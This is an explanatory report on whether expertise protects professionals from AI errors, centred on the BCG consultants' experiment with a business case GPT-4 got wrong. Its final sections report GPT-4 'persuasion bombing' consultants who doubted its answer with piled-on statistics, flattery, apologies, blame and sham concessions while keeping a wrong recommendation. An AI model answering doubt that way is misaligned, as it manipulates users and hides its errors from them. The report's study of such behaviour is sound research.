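# Whether domain expertise protects people from AI errors

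## What it means to be protected from an AI error

People who use AI at work get some wrong answers, which are often as fluent and confident as the right ones. Some users notice the mistakes and others adopt them. People often expect domain expertise to help users notice. Domain expertise means knowledge of the task's subject, such as radiology or corporate strategy, rather than skill with AI tools. Researchers in medicine, management and computer science have tested this expectation by giving wrong AI advice to people with different levels of expertise and recording their answers.

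*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical physician who would have diagnosed a patient's cancer working alone, but who defers to an AI system's incorrect advice, so the cancer goes undetected. This physician had enough expertise to be right and still ended up wrong. Suppose a less experienced colleague would have missed the cancer with or without the AI. The colleague is just as wrong, but the AI did not make the outcome worse for the colleague's patient. Anyone claiming that experts are "better protected" therefore has to specify whether experts end up wrong less often or are less often led into errors by AI.

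### Tasks the AI gets wrong

A task is beyond a model's competence when the model's answer to it is wrong or unreliable. This can be because of the task itself or because experimenters plant errors, as researchers have done with deliberately wrong suggestions on mammograms.

Users cannot easily tell which tasks an AI will fail on. The phrase "jagged frontier" refers to the uneven boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but on which it fails. It comes from an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, did worse on one business case than colleagues without it. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a Harvard Business School retrospective on that experiment, professionals have no obvious signal of which side of the boundary a task is on. Experienced people normally slow down when they sense that a case is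 hard, but that sense may be a poor guide to where the AI will fail.

Users can err by accepting wrong AI advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct AI advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers that measured these behaviours, lists several causes of each. Over-reliance can come from complacency or from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Under-reliance can come from confidence in one's own ability or from algorithm aversion, in which people lose faith in a system more quickly than in a human adviser who made the same mistake.

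Automation bias is only one explanation for a wrong final answer, which matters when counting cases of over-reliance. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Raees and Papangelis found that older work counts this as over-reliance, while the approach Schemmer and colleagues introduced does not, since the AI only confirmed an existing error. The older count makes beginners look especially gullible, because they start out wrong more often.

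### Four measures of expertise

Experimenters have measured expertise by years of experience, by specialty, by people's ratings of themselves, or by unaided accuracy, which is how often a person is right on the same cases without AI.

Years of experience, specialty and unaided accuracy can disagree as measures of expertise. Years measure exposure, which teaches little without feedback. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that physicians often receive no feedback on how their diagnoses turned out. Expertise also varies a good deal within a specialty. Unaided accuracy comes closest to measuring the knowledge in question, but it depends on the cases. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment whose 223 participants had on average 15.5 years of dermatology experience.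 On the five cases where the AI would mislead them, they were right only 51% of the time before they saw any advice, so they had a good deal less knowledge to protect on those cases than their years of experience suggest.

Self-rated expertise can be unrelated to accuracy. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser, and classed the top 30% on a self-rated scale of financial skill as experts. When the AI advised on every decision, the self-rated experts switched to its recommendation 38.2% of the time, against 73.4% for everyone else, although the advice was sound throughout. Some of that refusal was harmless, because each question had two good answers and the AI sometimes recommended one when the person had already chosen the other. The experiment mainly tested an AI that withholds advice on some decisions. Withholding advice raised later acceptance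 among the self-rated experts and seemed to lower it among the rest. The researchers found no such split when they replaced self-ratings with people's measured accuracy on their first answers.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning questions and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. Overestimation was concentrated among the weakest performers, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. An experiment that sorts people by self-rating may therefore count some of its weakest performers as experts and then report that experts under-rely on AI.

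Knowing their own abilities better may not help people resist bad advice. He and colleagues tried a tutorial that showed people where they had gone wrong, and it made their self-assessments more accurate. But in Liu's reanalysis of the same data, accuracy on questions with wrong advice stayed about the same after the tutorial.

### Ending up right and losing less

Accuracy under wrong advice is how often a person is right on cases where the AI's suggestion is wrong. Loss from wrong advice is unaided accuracy minus accuracy under wrong advice, in percentage points. Experts can do better than non-experts on one of these measures without doing better on the other.

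In an invented example, a novice reads a set of scans and gets 50% right alone and 30% right after wrong AI advice on the same scans. An expert gets 80% right alone and 60% right after the same advice. The expert is right twice as often after wrong advice, so a hospital would prefer the expert to read its scans. But the wrong advice caused each of them 20 extra errors per hundred scans. The expert already had a 30-point advantage without the AI, and the wrong advice didn't change it.

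Many reports that expertise "protects" people compare only their final accuracy, after they have seen the AI's advice. Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment with 258 people shows how misleading this can be. The experiment had six conditions, which varied in task complexity and type of uncertainty. Accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, but most of that spread was already present in people's first answers, before any advice. Looking only at final accuracy therefore made complexity seem to leave people more exposed to AI errors than it did. On average, accuracy fell from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it.

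Loss has a weakness of its own, which the colleague who would have missed the cancer anyway illustrates. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has no correct answers to give up, so a small loss can be a sign of ignorance. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that avoid this. Relative self-reliance is, among people who were right before seeing wrong advice, the share who stay right:

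relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

Relative AI reliance is, among people who were wrong before seeing correct advice, the share who switch to the right answer:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

Both measures range from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would keep every correct answer and accept every useful correction, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical ideal.

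If nobody in the invented example switches from a wrong first answer to the right one after wrong advice, the novice keeps 30 of 50 correct answers, a relative self-reliance of 60%, and the expert keeps 60 of 80, or 75%. The expert keeps correct answers more reliably, but both lose 20 because the expert has more to lose. Relative self-reliance measures how well a person withstands bad advice, but a patient or client probably cares about the loss, which measures how much damage the advice does.

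In real data, better resistance to wrong AI advice can come with less use of correct advice. Liu compared the dermatology experiment with one in which 244 people without special training judged art. Starting accuracy on the misleading cases was almost identical, at 51.0% in dermatology and 51.2% in art. The dermatology group lost 7 points and the art group 17, and relative self-reliance was 85% against 67%. The dermatology group therefore appears better protected, but it also accepted far fewer useful corrections, with a relative AI reliance of 10% against 31%. Liu treats the comparison as descriptive only, since both the tasks and the people differed. Within the art experiment, participants who were more accurate under wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 cases where the AI was right, so some of what looks like discernment is a general reluctance to take advice.

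### The break-even accuracy

Whether that reluctance pays depends on how often the AI is right. Let U be a person's unaided accuracy, R the person's accuracy when the advice is right, W the accuracy when the advice is wrong, and p the share of cases on which the AI is right. With the AI, the person is right on a share pR + (1 − p)W of all cases. The AI helps if this exceeds U:

pR + (1 − p)W > U

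Subtracting W from both sides gives p(R − W) > U − W, and so, as long as R is larger than W:

p > (U − W) ÷ (R − W)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, or how often the AI must be right for a given user to do better with it than without it. The top of the fraction is the loss from wrong advice, and the bottom is that loss plus the gain from right advice, R − U. Suppose right advice lifts the invented novice to 90% and the invented expert to 95%.

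| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (U) | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy under wrong advice (W) | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy under right advice (R) | 90% | 95% |
| Loss from wrong advice | 20 points | 20 points |
| Gain from right advice | 40 points | 15 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 33% | 57% |

An AI that is right 45% of the time raises the novice's accuracy from 50% to 57% and lowers the expert's from 80% to about 76%, even though wrong advice lowers both by 20 points. The AI has to be right more often to help the expert, because the expert has less to gain from correct advice. The novice breaks even when the AI is right 33% of the time. For the expert to break even at the same point, wrong advice would have to lower the expert's accuracy by no more than 7.5 points. Experts therefore have to resist AI errors better than novices do to get the same use out of a mediocre tool.

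Schemmer and colleagues discuss the case where an AI's errors are random, with no pattern that a person could learn to recognise, so knowledge doesn't help. The sensible policy is then to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate. Someone who always follows the AI has an R of 100% and a W of 0%, so the formula reduces to p > U. Expertise can improve on this policy only where an expert can detect some of the AI's errors.

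Their own experiment allows a rough check of the formula. About 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Alone they were right 55.5% of the time. Relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance 30%. If people were equally accurate on the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong, and kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with them, W is about 40% and R about 69%, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 54%. The experimenters had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, just under that threshold. As the formula predicts, people's accuracy fell with the AI's help, but the 1.6-point drop was not statistically significant. A second group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. They accepted more of the useful corrections, and their accuracy rose by 2.5 points. The same calculation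 puts their threshold at about 48%.

The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that unaided accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, the loss has to be calculated with U from the wrong-advice cases and the gain with U from the right-advice cases. The threshold is still loss divided by loss plus gain. The second assumption is that R and W are constant. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the AI adviser was right 80% of the time for twenty positions and then only 20% of the time. Participants' share of good moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five positions, then rose to 33% over the last five, although the adviser had not improved. People seem to have carried over their trust from the good period and then partly unlearned it. An expert used to an excellent tool may therefore be more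 exposed when it fails than R and W from a short experiment would suggest.

### What a study has to record

To measure accuracy under wrong advice, a researcher needs only cases with a known correct answer and advice that is wrong on some of them. To measure loss, the researcher also needs people's unaided accuracy on those same cases. Researchers can get this by having the same people read the cases without AI on another occasion, randomly assigning a comparable group to work without AI, or asking each person for a first answer before showing the advice. Unaided accuracy on other cases is not a substitute, because the cases the AI gets wrong may be unusually hard.

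Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance are harder to measure because they require each person's answer to each case before the AI's advice appears. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed used this two-step procedure, in which people answer first and then see the advice. But He and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking for an answer first was one of three techniques that reduced over-reliance. The procedure may therefore reduce the over-reliance it is used to measure, and a physician whose software displays its verdict alongside the scan could be misled more often than a two-step experiment would predict.

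Calculating the break-even accuracy requires both R and W, so the experiment must include both right and wrong advice. Including both also reveals who looks protected only because they reject all advice. However, the share of right advice in the experiment should not be taken as the AI's real accuracy. The hotel-review classifier was right 86% of the time before the experimenters selected the cases. If people had relied on it in the same way at that accuracy, they would have gained about nine points instead of losing one or two. Experiments that deliberately include a high share of errors are good for estimating W but poor for deciding whether to use the tool.

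Another problem is the small number of wrong-advice cases. Each person in the art and dermatology experiments had only five, so a single answer changes an individual's loss by 20 percentage points. Group averages may still be informative, but statements about particular experts are mostly noise.

Finally, participants must differ in expertise on the task, preferably by more than one measure. This is the requirement that studies of reliance meet least often. In 20 of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. When researchers recorded expertise at all, they mostly relied on self-reports.

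## Consultants given a business case that GPT-4 could not solve

Most experiments on reliance on AI recruit lay people or crowd workers. In a well-known exception from spring 2023, 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did typical consulting work with or without GPT-4. Of these, 373 were given a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The case was in their own field, and most of them could solve that kind of problem alone. Those who had GPT-4 solved it less often than those who didn't.

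*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), the working paper that reported the experiment, introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" to research on AI at work. *Organization Science* published a revised version with more statistical controls in March 2026. BCG's account for business readers, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), adds details about the training some consultants received and how the harm varied with skill. BCG collected the data, and three of its employees were on the research team.

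### The experiment

The participants were all junior consultants who had volunteered, with up to four years of work experience on average. They were highly selected, since BCG hires only about 1% of applicants. Taking part counted towards their annual bonuses, and BCG told supervisors which consultants finished in the top 20%, so participants had good reason to try.

Each consultant first solved a similar case without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned 129 consultants to do the main case without AI, 119 to do it with GPT-4, and 125 to do it with GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training on how to use the tool (a "prompt engineering overview"). Both AI groups used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, through a chat tool that worked much like ChatGPT. Everyone had an hour but could submit early.

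This design measures how much wrong advice hurt each group's performance, but it does not measure relative self-reliance because nobody in the AI groups answered the main case before consulting GPT-4.

### Why GPT-4 got the case wrong

The case concerned Kleding, a fictitious company with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and the question had one right answer. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial results by brand and notes from interviews with company insiders, and wrote a note of 500 to 750 words recommending a brand, with reasons and suggestions for improving it.

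The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but consultants had to read it together with the interview notes, which contained details that changed what the figures meant. As an invented example, a spreadsheet might show one brand growing much faster than the others, while a manager mentions in an interview that most of the growth came from a single large order that won't be repeated. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, someone who combined all the information would reach a different conclusion from the one GPT-4 gave when it received the instructions, the data and the interviews.

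GPT-4 therefore had the information it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. Candelon and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness of language models at the time, which were more likely to make mistakes when they had to weigh nuanced interview material against numbers. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, but a consultant could still reach the right one by prompting it to think the problem through more carefully. Consultants could also ignore GPT-4 and use their own judgment.

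The researchers started from the type of business case BCG uses in job interviews and revised it several times to get one that skilled people would usually solve and GPT-4 would not. Unlike the dermatology participants in Liu's reanalysis, most of the consultants had the knowledge the case required, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more. The case is a good test of whether people keep relying on what they already know, but it probably overstates how much AI errors reduce accuracy on cases that people also find hard.

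### How many consultants got it right

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct | 84.4% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Loss compared with no AI | – | 13.8 points | 24.4 points |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating for coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two groups given GPT-4, about 65% of consultants answered correctly, compared with 84.4% of those without it. People often report this drop of 19 percentage points as "19%", as does the abstract of the journal version, but relative to 84.4% it is a fall of about 23%, which is why BCG's account uses that figure.

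Both losses are statistically significant, but the estimates of their size are imprecise. Based on the published standard errors, the true loss was probably between 4 and 24 points for consultants who had GPT-4 alone, and between 14 and 35 points for those who also had the training.

The loss does not say how many people GPT-4 led astray, because some consultants may have solved the case only with its help. Random assignment still allows a lower bound. About 84.4% of the consultants in each AI group would have solved the case alone, since the groups were alike apart from chance. If GPT-4 rescued nobody who would otherwise have failed, the number it led astray equals the net drop. If it rescued some people, it must have led astray that many more to produce the same drop. So the share of would-be solvers who were led astray is at least:

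- 13.8 ÷ 84.4 = 16% with GPT-4 alone
- 24.4 ÷ 84.4 = 29% with GPT-4 and training

GPT-4 could have rescued at most 15.6% of each group, the share who would have failed alone. If it rescued all of them, it led astray 35% of the would-be solvers in the first group and 47% in the second. These are upper bounds, and the true figures are likely nearer the lower bounds, because GPT-4's first answer was wrong and a consultant who was already struggling would have needed to prompt it well to get a better one. In the terms of the previous section, the consultants' relative self-reliance was at most about 84% with GPT-4 alone and 71% with the training.

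The researchers didn't require anyone to rely on GPT-4, but over 97% of the consultants with access to it used it at least once. Many accepted its answer at face value, and several told Candelon and colleagues that they found its reasons very convincing. Those reasons were weak evidence for the answer, because GPT-4 produced the answer first and the reasons afterwards. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the consultants who did badly with AI tended to adopt its output without questioning it. Those who succeeded either divided the work with GPT-4 or worked closely with it throughout.

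Consultants could also have reached wrong answers without trusting GPT-4's recommendation much. A consultant who let GPT-4 summarise the interviews might have missed crucial details and made an honest mistake as a result. The overall accuracy figures cannot distinguish this from simple deference, but the remedies differ. Being more sceptical of GPT-4's conclusions would address deference, while consultants who relied on a summary would need to read the interviews themselves.

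### The training that came with a warning

Consultants who were trained to use GPT-4 did worse than those who were simply given it, which is surprising because the training included a warning. Candelon and colleagues describe a session in which consultants learned good practice for using GPT-4, saw it applied to an example, and practised on the baseline case they had just completed. The trainers told them about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem solving, showed them an example of it failing at reasoning, and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of task.

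BCG's account suggests that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. A consultant who has just learned to write good prompts may assume that a well-prompted answer is a good answer. Alternatively, practice with GPT-4 may have encouraged people to use it for more of the work, and the warning may have been too general to counteract that. On the separate set of tasks that GPT-4 did well, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the training led consultants to copy more of its output, which helped them. If they did the same on this case, it would have hurt them. The experiment did not test either explanation.

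The difference between the two AI groups is also less certain than the harm from using GPT-4. The gap of about 10 points is significant only at the 10% level, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10, so it could plausibly be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a half-hour session with an explicit warning did not remove the harm. It is unclear whether the session made the harm worse, and one session at one firm provides little evidence about longer or more specific training.

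A consultant given a general warning that GPT-4 sometimes reasons badly also still doesn't know whether it has done so on this case. The only way to find out was to work through the interviews and the spreadsheet independently, which is most of the work GPT-4 was supposed to save.

### Faster work and more convincing mistakes

Consultants with GPT-4 took almost 7 minutes (18%) less than those without it, and consultants who also had the training took more than 11 minutes (30%) less. After adjustment for how quickly each person had done the baseline case, the time saved fell to under 5 minutes for the GPT-4 group without training and barely changed for the group with it.

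The consultants had an hour and no obvious reason to finish early, because a senior BCG manager told the researchers that the firm does not consider time spent when it evaluates work that arrives by the deadline. The group that spent the least time was also wrong most often. Speed may not have caused the mistakes, since consultants who trusted GPT-4's answer would have both finished early and been wrong. But most people who submitted a wrong answer probably had time left to check it.

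The researchers also had business school students and BCG consultants who had not taken part rate each note from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. The raters did not know which brand was the right answer. Notes written with GPT-4 scored higher on average, as the table above shows, whether their answers were right or wrong.

The regressions in the journal version give separate estimates for right and wrong answers. Adding the estimated effect of GPT-4 to the average for consultants without it gives roughly the following ratings:

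| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 and training | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Wrong answers written with GPT-4 were rated more coherent than right answers written without it. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong and the estimates for wrong answers have wide margins of error. Still, once some consultants were using AI, a higher coherence rating was at best a weak sign that an answer was right.

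A manager at a consultancy often reads a junior colleague's recommendation without redoing the analysis, and coherence is one of the few things the manager can judge quickly. Among consultants working without AI, right answers scored slightly higher for coherence than wrong ones, so it was a weak sign of correctness. GPT-4 raised the coherence of both right and wrong answers. A senior reviewer would therefore need to check the recommendation against the spreadsheet and the interviews, as the junior consultant should have done. The experiment did not test whether experienced reviewers would catch the mistakes, because the graders' job was to rate the writing.

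### Did more expert consultants lose less?

The experiment shows that people who know enough to solve a problem can still be misled by AI on it. The published results provide little evidence on whether those with more knowledge were misled less.

The study had two measures related to expertise, tenure at BCG and accuracy on a single baseline case done without AI, and both predicted success on the main case. Consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were 11.8 percentage points less likely to be right than those who had been there longer. Those who had solved the baseline case were 10.9 points more likely to be right than those who had not. Both estimates adjust for the consultants' assigned group and for characteristics such as gender and location.

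These figures are easy to misread as evidence that expertise protected people from GPT-4's mistake. They are averages over all 373 consultants, including the 129 who had no AI. Newer consultants might simply have been worse at the case. To find out whether AI hurt them more, a researcher would need a regression with an interaction term, which allows the effect of AI to differ between newer and longer-serving consultants:

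correct = a + b × AI + c × newer + d × (AI × newer)

If consultants with a year or less at BCG lose more from GPT-4's mistake than longer-serving consultants do, the gap in correctness between the two groups should shift against the newer consultants when both have GPT-4. The journal version's regressions on correctness don't test for this shift, because they leave out the interaction between having GPT-4 and being new to BCG. Their estimate for newer consultants is an average of the gap without GPT-4 and the gap with it.

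Three invented scenarios show how much newer and more experienced consultants can differ without changing this average. In each scenario, half the consultants are newer, and overall 84% are right without AI and 65% are right with it, which is close to the real results.

| | Longer-serving: without AI → with AI | Newer: without AI → with AI | Loss for longer-serving | Loss for newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
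| Experience makes no difference to the loss | 90% → 71% | 78% → 59% | 19 points | 19 points |
| Experience protects | 84% → 74% | 84% → 56% | 10 points | 28 points |
| Experienced people lose more | 96% → 68% | 72% → 62% | 28 points | 10 points |

About two thirds of the consultants had AI, so the average gap between newer and longer-serving consultants is about 12 points in all three scenarios. The published figure of 11.8 points fits each of them equally well, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The 10.9-point figure for solving the baseline case has the same problem.

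BCG's account contains the only published result that directly addresses the question. Candelon and colleagues write that GPT-4 hurt performance at all levels of baseline proficiency and tended to hurt less proficient consultants more. They put the harm at 17% for the top performers and 23% for everyone. Taken at face value, this supports the idea that better consultants were somewhat protected.

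This finding is hard to rely on because the article's text gives no figure for the weaker consultants, reports no statistical test, and does not make clear what the 17% is relative to. If it is a relative fall, like BCG's 23%, part of the difference could be arithmetic, because the same loss in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting accuracy. In the first scenario in the table, both groups lose 19 points, which is 21% of the longer-serving consultants' starting accuracy and 24% of the newer ones'.

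The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. If the top performers were half the sample, both halves would have done equally well without AI, and 17% is a relative fall, then the top half lost about 14 points and the bottom half about 24. With 373 consultants split this way, the margin of error on the difference between the two losses is about 17 points in either direction, so chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points. To be detectable at the usual 5% level, the difference would have to be almost as large as the average loss.

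The measures of expertise were also weak, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Solving one earlier case is partly luck, and a capable consultant can misread a single spreadsheet. This noise tends to make any protective effect look smaller than it is. Tenure at BCG is also an imperfect measure of experience, because some recruits arrive after years of work elsewhere. In the regression with these measures, native English speakers were 9.6 points less likely to be right, with no obvious reason, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any one coefficient.

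The range of expertise was also narrow. The researchers compared very capable junior consultants who differed only slightly in experience, and they had no comparison group without business training. They note in a footnote to the journal version that their findings may differ for more experienced managers in higher-level roles. A partner with twenty years in the retail industry might have recognised the significance of the interview notes immediately, or might have been too busy to read anything but GPT-4's summary.

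### The 18 tasks GPT-4 could do

The other 385 consultants worked on developing a new shoe. They answered 18 questions, which included brainstorming ideas, segmenting the market and writing a press release, and GPT-4 was good at all of them. In the journal version, graders rated the consultants' answers about 30% higher with GPT-4 alone and 34% higher with GPT-4 and the training. Consultants with AI also answered more of the questions and worked about a quarter faster. The widely quoted gain of 40% comes from the working paper, in which two graders rated each answer instead of three.

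Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that on these tasks, consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 43% over their own earlier scores with AI, against 17% for the top half. Part of this difference probably has nothing to do with AI. People who score badly once tend to do better the next time because some of their first result was bad luck, and people who score well tend to do worse for the same reason. But the difference also fits the break-even calculation, where people who are less accurate on their own have more to gain from good advice.

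On the shoe tasks, consultants who tried to improve on GPT-4's draft usually made it worse. Candelon and colleagues found that for every 10% by which a consultant's final answer differed from the draft, it fell about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. Copying the draft was close to the best policy on these tasks but the wrong one on the Kleding case.

A consultant therefore needed to know which kind of task they had. The researchers argue that this is hard, and the Kleding results are consistent with that, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Each consultant did only one set of tasks, so nobody switched from a task GPT-4 did well to one it did badly. The experiment can't show whether a run of good answers on the shoe tasks would have made consultants trust GPT-4 more on the Kleding case, or whether they would have noticed the difference and become more careful.

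### How much one case can show about the frontier

The idea of a jagged frontier is broader than this evidence. The researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be similarly complex, with one inside GPT-4's abilities and the other just outside them. Only one task was outside the frontier, which they acknowledge as a limitation in the journal version. Their diagram of a jagged line running through tasks of equal difficulty is an illustration and was not plotted from data. They also note that the idea of a jagged frontier was not in the plan they registered before the experiment.

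The paper defines the frontier in two ways. In most of the paper, a task is outside the frontier if GPT-4 does it badly. In places, though, the frontier is the line between tasks where people do better with AI and tasks where they do worse. On the second definition, AI makes people worse at tasks outside the frontier by definition. The first is the one needed for asking whether expertise helps, because it leaves open whether people notice the AI's mistakes. Under the first definition, an expert can use AI on a task it does badly and still get the right answer, as 60% to 71% of the consultants did.

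Because there was only one case, its peculiarities also cannot be separated from the general effect. GPT-4's mistake on the Kleding case came with a plausible argument and a spreadsheet that seemed to support it. An error that contradicted something every consultant knows, such as a basic accounting rule, might have misled very few. The loss of 14 to 24 points is best read as evidence that a well-disguised error can mislead many capable professionals, not as an estimate of how often AI errors mislead consultants in general.

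All of these results concern the GPT-4 of April 2023. The researchers write that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, and neither the working paper nor the journal version reports a rerun of the Kleding case on a later model. BCG ran another experiment in 2024, but with different tasks. Generalist consultants worked on three data-science problems, including one in which they judged whether statistical output from ChatGPT was meaningful, and BCG compared them with its data scientists (*Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities*, 2024).

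If a current model gets the Kleding case right, consultants who follow its advice will too, and the loss in accuracy from using AI will disappear. That would not show that consultants had become better at noticing mistakes. Testing that would require a new case that the current model gets wrong, and the researchers already found such a case hard to design in 2023.

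## What happened when consultants questioned the AI's answer

The Kleding results show how many consultants reached the right answer with GPT-4, but not how they used it. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral candidate at Warwick Business School, and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original experiment, studied the consultants' logged conversations with GPT-4. In one study they sorted consultants by how they worked with GPT-4, and in the other they examined its replies when consultants tried to check its answer.

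### Three ways of working with GPT-4

The first study covered 244 consultants. The original experiment also gave GPT-4 to 244 consultants, 119 without training and 125 with it, so these are almost certainly the same people. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three styles of work that the consultants adopted on their own.

| Style | Share | Approximate number | How they used GPT-4 |
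|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | 146 | Worked with it throughout, splitting the task into steps, asking for checks and disputing its output |
| Centaur | 14% | 34 | Did the analysis themselves and used it for support, such as explaining a method or polishing their text |
| Self-automator | 27% | 66 | Handed over the whole task and accepted the result with little or no editing |

According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, a summary of the working paper, 44% of the self-automators changed nothing in GPT-4's output. That is about 29 people. About 85 of the 244 consultants got the case wrong. Even if all 29 were among them, roughly two thirds of the wrong answers came from people who had at least edited GPT-4's output.

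The centaurs were the most accurate group. Candelon and colleagues, the Harvard summary, and Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, report only this ranking, without a percentage for any group. The overall results put some limits on the missing percentages. About 159 of the 244 consultants were right. If the 34 centaurs did as well as the consultants without AI, at 84%, the other 210 averaged 62%. If all 34 centaurs were right, the other 210 averaged 60%. Either way, those 210 were more than 20 points less accurate than the consultants who worked without GPT-4.

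With only 34 centaurs, the ranking could also be partly luck. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the centaurs would have had to be right about 80% of the time, compared with about 63% for the other consultants.

### Whether the centaurs knew more

The consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have done better because of how they worked or because they were better consultants to begin with. Walsh writes that the centaurs relied on their own domain expertise, and someone who can do the analysis has less need to delegate it.

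Suppose the centaurs were right 84% of the time and everyone else 62%. To tell how much the centaurs' method helped, we would also need to know how each group would have scored without AI. If the groups were equally skilled and both would have scored 84%, the centaurs lost nothing and the others lost 22 points, so the method explains the whole gap. But if the centaurs were stronger consultants who would have scored 100%, and the others would have scored 82%, then the centaurs lost 16 points and the others 20, so the method made little difference.

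None of the three accounts breaks the styles down by tenure or by score on the baseline case. The original experiment collected both, so it should be possible to check whether the centaurs started out ahead on those measures. A cleaner test would assign people to styles at random.

The centaurs' reported reasons have more to do with caution than with knowledge. In follow-up interviews, centaurs suggested that they were partly trying to avoid becoming too reliant on AI. The Harvard summary adds that they were wary of changing how they worked, and that some had ethical concerns about taking credit for text an AI had written. Their questions to GPT-4 were not especially advanced. One consultant asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. A consultant with much more expertise than their colleagues would probably not have needed to ask.

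That example also suggests why the method could protect people who know no more than others. GPT-4's mistake on the Kleding case was in its conclusion, which a consultant who only asks for a formula may never see, or may see after reaching their own. The centaurs may therefore have avoided the wrong advice instead of recognising it as wrong. Avoiding the advice is a disadvantage on tasks that GPT-4 does well, such as the shoe tasks.

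If these are the same 244 people, about half of them had practised using GPT-4 in a half-hour training before the case, which may have changed how they worked. Candelon and colleagues write that nobody received different instructions about how to work with the AI, and their article does not compare the working styles of trained and untrained consultants.

### How GPT-4 replied to consultants who doubted it

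Cyborgs used many recommended practices for working with AI, such as asking GPT-4 to check its work and pointing out contradictions. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4's confident justifications of wrong answers still convinced some Cyborgs. The second study looked at what those justifications contained.

Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes three stages. When consultants first asked about a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics and information to support it. If they pressed further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. If they kept going, the replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

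Suppose GPT-4 has recommended a fast-growing brand, and a consultant asks whether one large order explains the growth. GPT-4 might reply with growth rates and market comparisons that favour the brand. When the consultant asks again, it might apologise for the confusion, praise the question, describe a careful review of the data and recommend the same brand. The consultant would then have two more pages of analysis but still not know whether the order explains the growth.

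In one reply, GPT-4 apologised and then blamed the consultant, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data". In another, it told a consultant, "You are correct in your assessment". Walsh lists this apparent concession among the emotional appeals that encouraged consultants to accept GPT-4's position.

The logs don't show why GPT-4 replied as it did. Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". A simpler interpretation is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, which already contained GPT-4's recommendation and its reasons. Careful prompting could get a better answer out of GPT-4 on this case, so asking it to redo the analysis step by step may work better than asking it to justify a conclusion it has already given.

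### How many consultants changed their minds

Published accounts disagree about the size of the second study. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. The most likely explanation is that the logs cover all 244 consultants and that 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's answer. Walsh's summary describes the 72 as people who attempted this. The number of prompts also fits this explanation. Consultants with GPT-4 spent roughly half an hour on the case, so 72 people would have had to write about two prompts a minute, or 60 each, to produce all 4,339. An average of 18 each across 244 people is much more plausible.

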